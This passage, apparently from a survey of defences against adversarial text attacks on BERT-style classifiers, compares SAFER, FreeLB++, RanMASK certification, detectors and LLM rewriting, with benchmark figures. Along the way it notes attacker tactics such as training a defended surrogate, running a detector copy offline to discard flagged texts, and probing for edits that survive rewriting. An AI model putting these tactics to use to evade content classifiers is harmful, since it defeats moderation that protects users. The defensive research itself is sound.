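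Results for SAFER, a defence from 2020, suggest that a defence can be much more accurate on adversarial examples made for an undefended model than under direct attack. SAFER makes many copies of a text with random synonyms and combines the classifier's answers. In *Text-CRS*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) tested it on TextFooler examples that had fooled an undefended BERT, and it labelled 93.2% of the AG News examples correctly. When Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) ran TextFooler directly against SAFER on AG News in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, accuracy fell to 31.8%.

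The two experiments also used different texts and settings. In the second, SAFER didn't know which synonyms the attacker would use. But even when SAFER had the attacker's synonym list, its accuracy under attack was only 46.6%, about half its accuracy on the fixed examples.

A good result on a fixed set of adversarial examples shows only that the victim model resists those examples, so it can overstate how well a defence resists transfer. The examples usually come from attacking an undefended surrogate, and the attack usually stops as soon as the surrogate's label changes. A determined attacker could train a surrogate with the same defence, keep altering the text after the label changes, or submit several versions.

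### Comparing defences under the same attack

Li, Xu and colleagues ran fresh attacks on BERT with 11 existing or new defences. Each attack could change up to 30% of the words in an AG News text or 10% in an IMDB review, and could send up to 50 queries per word of text. The table shows six cases, and its last four columns give accuracy after the attack.

| Defence | AG News, unaltered | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, TextBugger | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, TextBugger |
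|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 23.5% | 10.3% | 5.3% |
| Adversarial examples in training | 94.4% | 38.6% | 43.3% | 19.0% | 16.1% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 32.9% | 29.4% | 22.9% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 55.9% | 45.3% | 42.9% |
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 41.2% | 39.5% | 40.0% |
| RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9% | 45.0% | 22.0% | 18.0% |

Adding adversarial examples to the training data helped more on AG News than on MR. The results don't necessarily conflict, because AG News has about 13 times as many training texts and the attacks on it had stricter limits. It is less clear whether the benchmark's results apply to misspellings, because its description of TextBugger mentions only replacements from word vectors.

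FreeLB and FreeLB++ train on altered word vectors instead of altered words. At each training step, the program searches for the shift δ to a text's vectors X that most increases the model's error L, then adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce that error:

min over θ of E[max over δ of L(f(X + δ), y)]

The method needs no list of synonyms, so it doesn't depend on knowing the attacker's list. FreeLB keeps the shift δ within a small fixed distance. Li, Xu and colleagues removed that limit to create FreeLB++, so the shift can grow with each step of the search, up to the number of steps times the step size. With 30 steps on AG News, the model trained on a much wider range of changes. More than 30 steps reduced its robustness, perhaps because the shifted vectors no longer resembled the original text.

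FreeLB++ did best against TextFooler and TextBugger on both datasets, but not against every attack. When BERT-Attack altered AG News texts, FreeLB++ kept 41.8% accuracy, compared with 43.9% for FreeLB and 49.5% for RanMASK. In the best result for FreeLB++ in the table, TextBugger still reduced its accuracy by 39 points.

### Detecting altered text

A defender can also try to recognize an altered text and reject it or send it to a moderator. Spelling errors are a poor signal, since ordinary texts contain them too. Synonym attacks tend to introduce rare words, so a detector can replace rare words with more common ones and flag the text if the classifier's confidence changes sharply.

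False alarms are a serious problem when attacks are uncommon. In Morris and colleagues' experiment, people flagged 57% of TextFooler's sentences and 18.6% of the originals. Half of the sentences were altered, so about three-quarters of the flags were correct. If only 1 text in 100 were altered, the same people checking 10,000 texts would flag 57 of the 100 altered ones and about 1,841 of the 9,900 genuine ones. Only 3% of the flagged texts would be adversarial. The same would be true of an automatic detector with these error rates.

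A detector examines the text itself, so it can also catch transferred examples. An attacker who knows how the detector works can run a copy offline and discard anything it flags, but this leaves fewer usable changes. The stricter rules in TFAdjusted similarly limited the changes TextFooler could make and lowered its success rate, so a detector can make attacks less successful even if it never flags one.

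### Rewriting the input

A defender can have a language model rewrite every text before it is classified, rather than reject suspicious texts. *Reformulation is All You Need* (2025) tests this with GPT-4o, which paraphrased texts, summarized them, or translated them into another language and back. DeepWordBug, PWWS, TextFooler and TextBugger had cut the accuracy of BERT and RoBERTa classifiers from over 90% to below 20%, and the paper reports that rewriting substantially restored it. A much smaller model, GPT-2, did about as well after learning from the rewriting system, which would reduce the computation the defence needs.

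Rewriting the text with a language model can counter both attacks. The model can turn "fo0lish" back into "foolish", and it may replace an odd synonym with a more common word. Rewriting should also work on transferred examples, since many of them depend on an exact choice of words. But the researchers rewrote texts that the attacks had already altered, so this was another test on fixed examples. An attacker who queried the whole system could look for changes that survive rewriting.

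A rewriter also can't recover a meaning that the attack has removed. If TextFooler has changed "a riveting ride" to "a baffling ride", a faithful paraphrase will keep the new meaning. *ExplainableGuard* (2025) uses a language model to identify suspicious words, explain why they are suspicious and clean the text. In one example, the model flags "gurl" as a misspelling of "girl". In another, it labels "hate" in the final sentence as a substitution meant to reverse the sentiment. That may be correct, but a real reviewer could also have written "hate" there, and removing it would then change an honest opinion.

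Older methods rewrite less of the text. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes one that hides some of the words and uses a model like BERT to fill the gaps. This improved accuracy under TextFooler, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug. A later method, DiffuseDef, changes the classifier's internal vectors instead of the words. It adds random noise to the vectors, removes it in several steps and averages the results of several runs. According to the survey, DiffuseDef has the best accuracy under common black-box and white-box attacks.

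### Guaranteeing a label

All of these defences could fail against an attack nobody has tried yet. A certified defence instead proves that no change to a given text within stated limits can alter its label.

One approach starts with the list of permitted synonyms for each word and calculates the highest and lowest values that each number in the network could take for any combination of them. If the correct label has the highest score even in the worst case, no permitted combination can change the prediction. But the ranges widen from layer to layer and become too loose to be useful for a model as large as BERT. The guarantee also doesn't cover synonyms that aren't on the list.

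Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) avoid both problems with RanMASK, a method they present in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*. It makes many copies of a text, hides random words in each, and runs a classifier trained on texts with hidden words on every copy. The label is then chosen by a vote over the predictions. An altered word can affect only the predictions for copies in which it remains visible.

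Suppose a review has 20 words and each copy shows 4 of them. There are 4,845 ways to choose the 4 visible words. If an attacker changes 2 words, 3,060 of these choices include neither, so at most 36.8% of the copies contain an altered word. If the classifier labelled 90% of the original copies "positive", at least 53.2% would still be "positive" even if the label of every altered copy switched. Changing any 2 words therefore cannot change the majority label.

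With 3 altered words, up to 50.9% of the copies could switch. That could leave "positive" with only 39.1%, so there is no guarantee. In general, for a text of h words with k visible, the label is safe from d changes if

p − [1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k)] > 0.5

Here p is the share of votes for the correct label, and C(h, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from h. The program estimates p from a random sample of copies, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence, which was 95% in the paper's experiments.

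Zeng and colleagues tighten the bound by assuming that, before the attack, copies containing a word that is later altered were classified correctly only about as often as the rest. This holds on average for randomly chosen positions, but an attacker chooses which words to change. Copies that keep the word "love" may be more likely than average to be classified as "positive", so changing "love" could remove more correct votes than the tightened bound allows for. The published figures are therefore less strict than the calculation above.

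When RanMASK hid 90% of the words, it certified more than half of AG News texts against any change to five words. Accuracy on unaltered texts was 91.1%, compared with 96.2% when it hid 40%. On the film-review sentences of SST-2, it certified more than half against only two changes, and accuracy fell to 83.3%. A news topic is usually clear from several words, but a review's sentiment may depend on one or two, which most of the masked copies would hide.

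TextFooler typically changes more words than these limits allow. Against an undefended BERT, it changed 22% of the words in AG News texts, or about nine words per text. RanMASK can still resist some attacks beyond its guarantee, as its after-attack accuracy in the benchmark shows.

The guarantee covers misspellings as well as synonyms, since it holds whatever the altered word becomes. It doesn't cover TextBugger's inserted space, which splits one word into two, because the proof assumes that the number of words stays the same. Within its limits, the guarantee holds for both transferred examples and direct attacks.

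*Text-CRS* extends certification to inserted, deleted and reordered words. Against synonym substitution, it certified 92.8% of AG News texts with BERT, compared with 92.0% for SAFER. These percentages include texts whose labels are guaranteed only against very small changes, and fewer texts can be certified against larger ones. As a larger example, Zhang and colleagues describe a 50-word text that keeps its label even if an attacker replaces every word with one of its four closest synonyms. By comparison, TextFooler considers up to 50 neighbours for each word.

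*MaskPure* (2024) claims to be more efficient than RanMASK because it hides only 60% of the words to reach its best guarantee on AG News, which covers changes to two words. But RanMASK also guarantees two words when it hides 60%, with higher accuracy (95.7% compared with 94.0%), and guarantees five when it hides 90%. *RobustMask* (2025) applies random masking to models that rank search results.

### Hiding scores, limiting queries and keeping the model secret

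Hiding the confidence scores stops both query attacks as published, and some defences do this by accident. Li, Xu and colleagues normally averaged the classifier's raw scores over SAFER's copies. When they gave the attacker each label's share of the votes instead, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 31.8% to 78.6%.

If all 100 copies vote "sports", a good replacement may lower their confidence without changing any votes. TextFooler then detects no progress and moves on. The classifier hasn't become much better at classifying altered text, so Li, Xu and colleagues recommend testing with averaged scores. Hiding the scores helps against a transfer attack only if the attacker planned to train the surrogate on the victim's outputs, and He and colleagues' attack still worked without the scores.

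Limiting queries and watching for users who submit many near-identical texts also hinder direct attacks, but neither measure catches a transferred example, which needs only one submission. TextBugger makes the same point about services that limit calls. Limits make it harder to copy the victim model or to try ten versions of each text, but an attacker with public training data needs to do neither.

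Keeping the model secret is more relevant to transfer, because the attacker has to guess what to imitate. Na and colleagues found low transfer rates between models with different designs and training data, which suggests that a wrong guess often makes the attack fail. But secrecy is a weak defence if the owner fine-tuned a popular public model or used a well-known dataset. It also failed to protect Perspective in 2018, when TextBugger examples made on other models fooled it.
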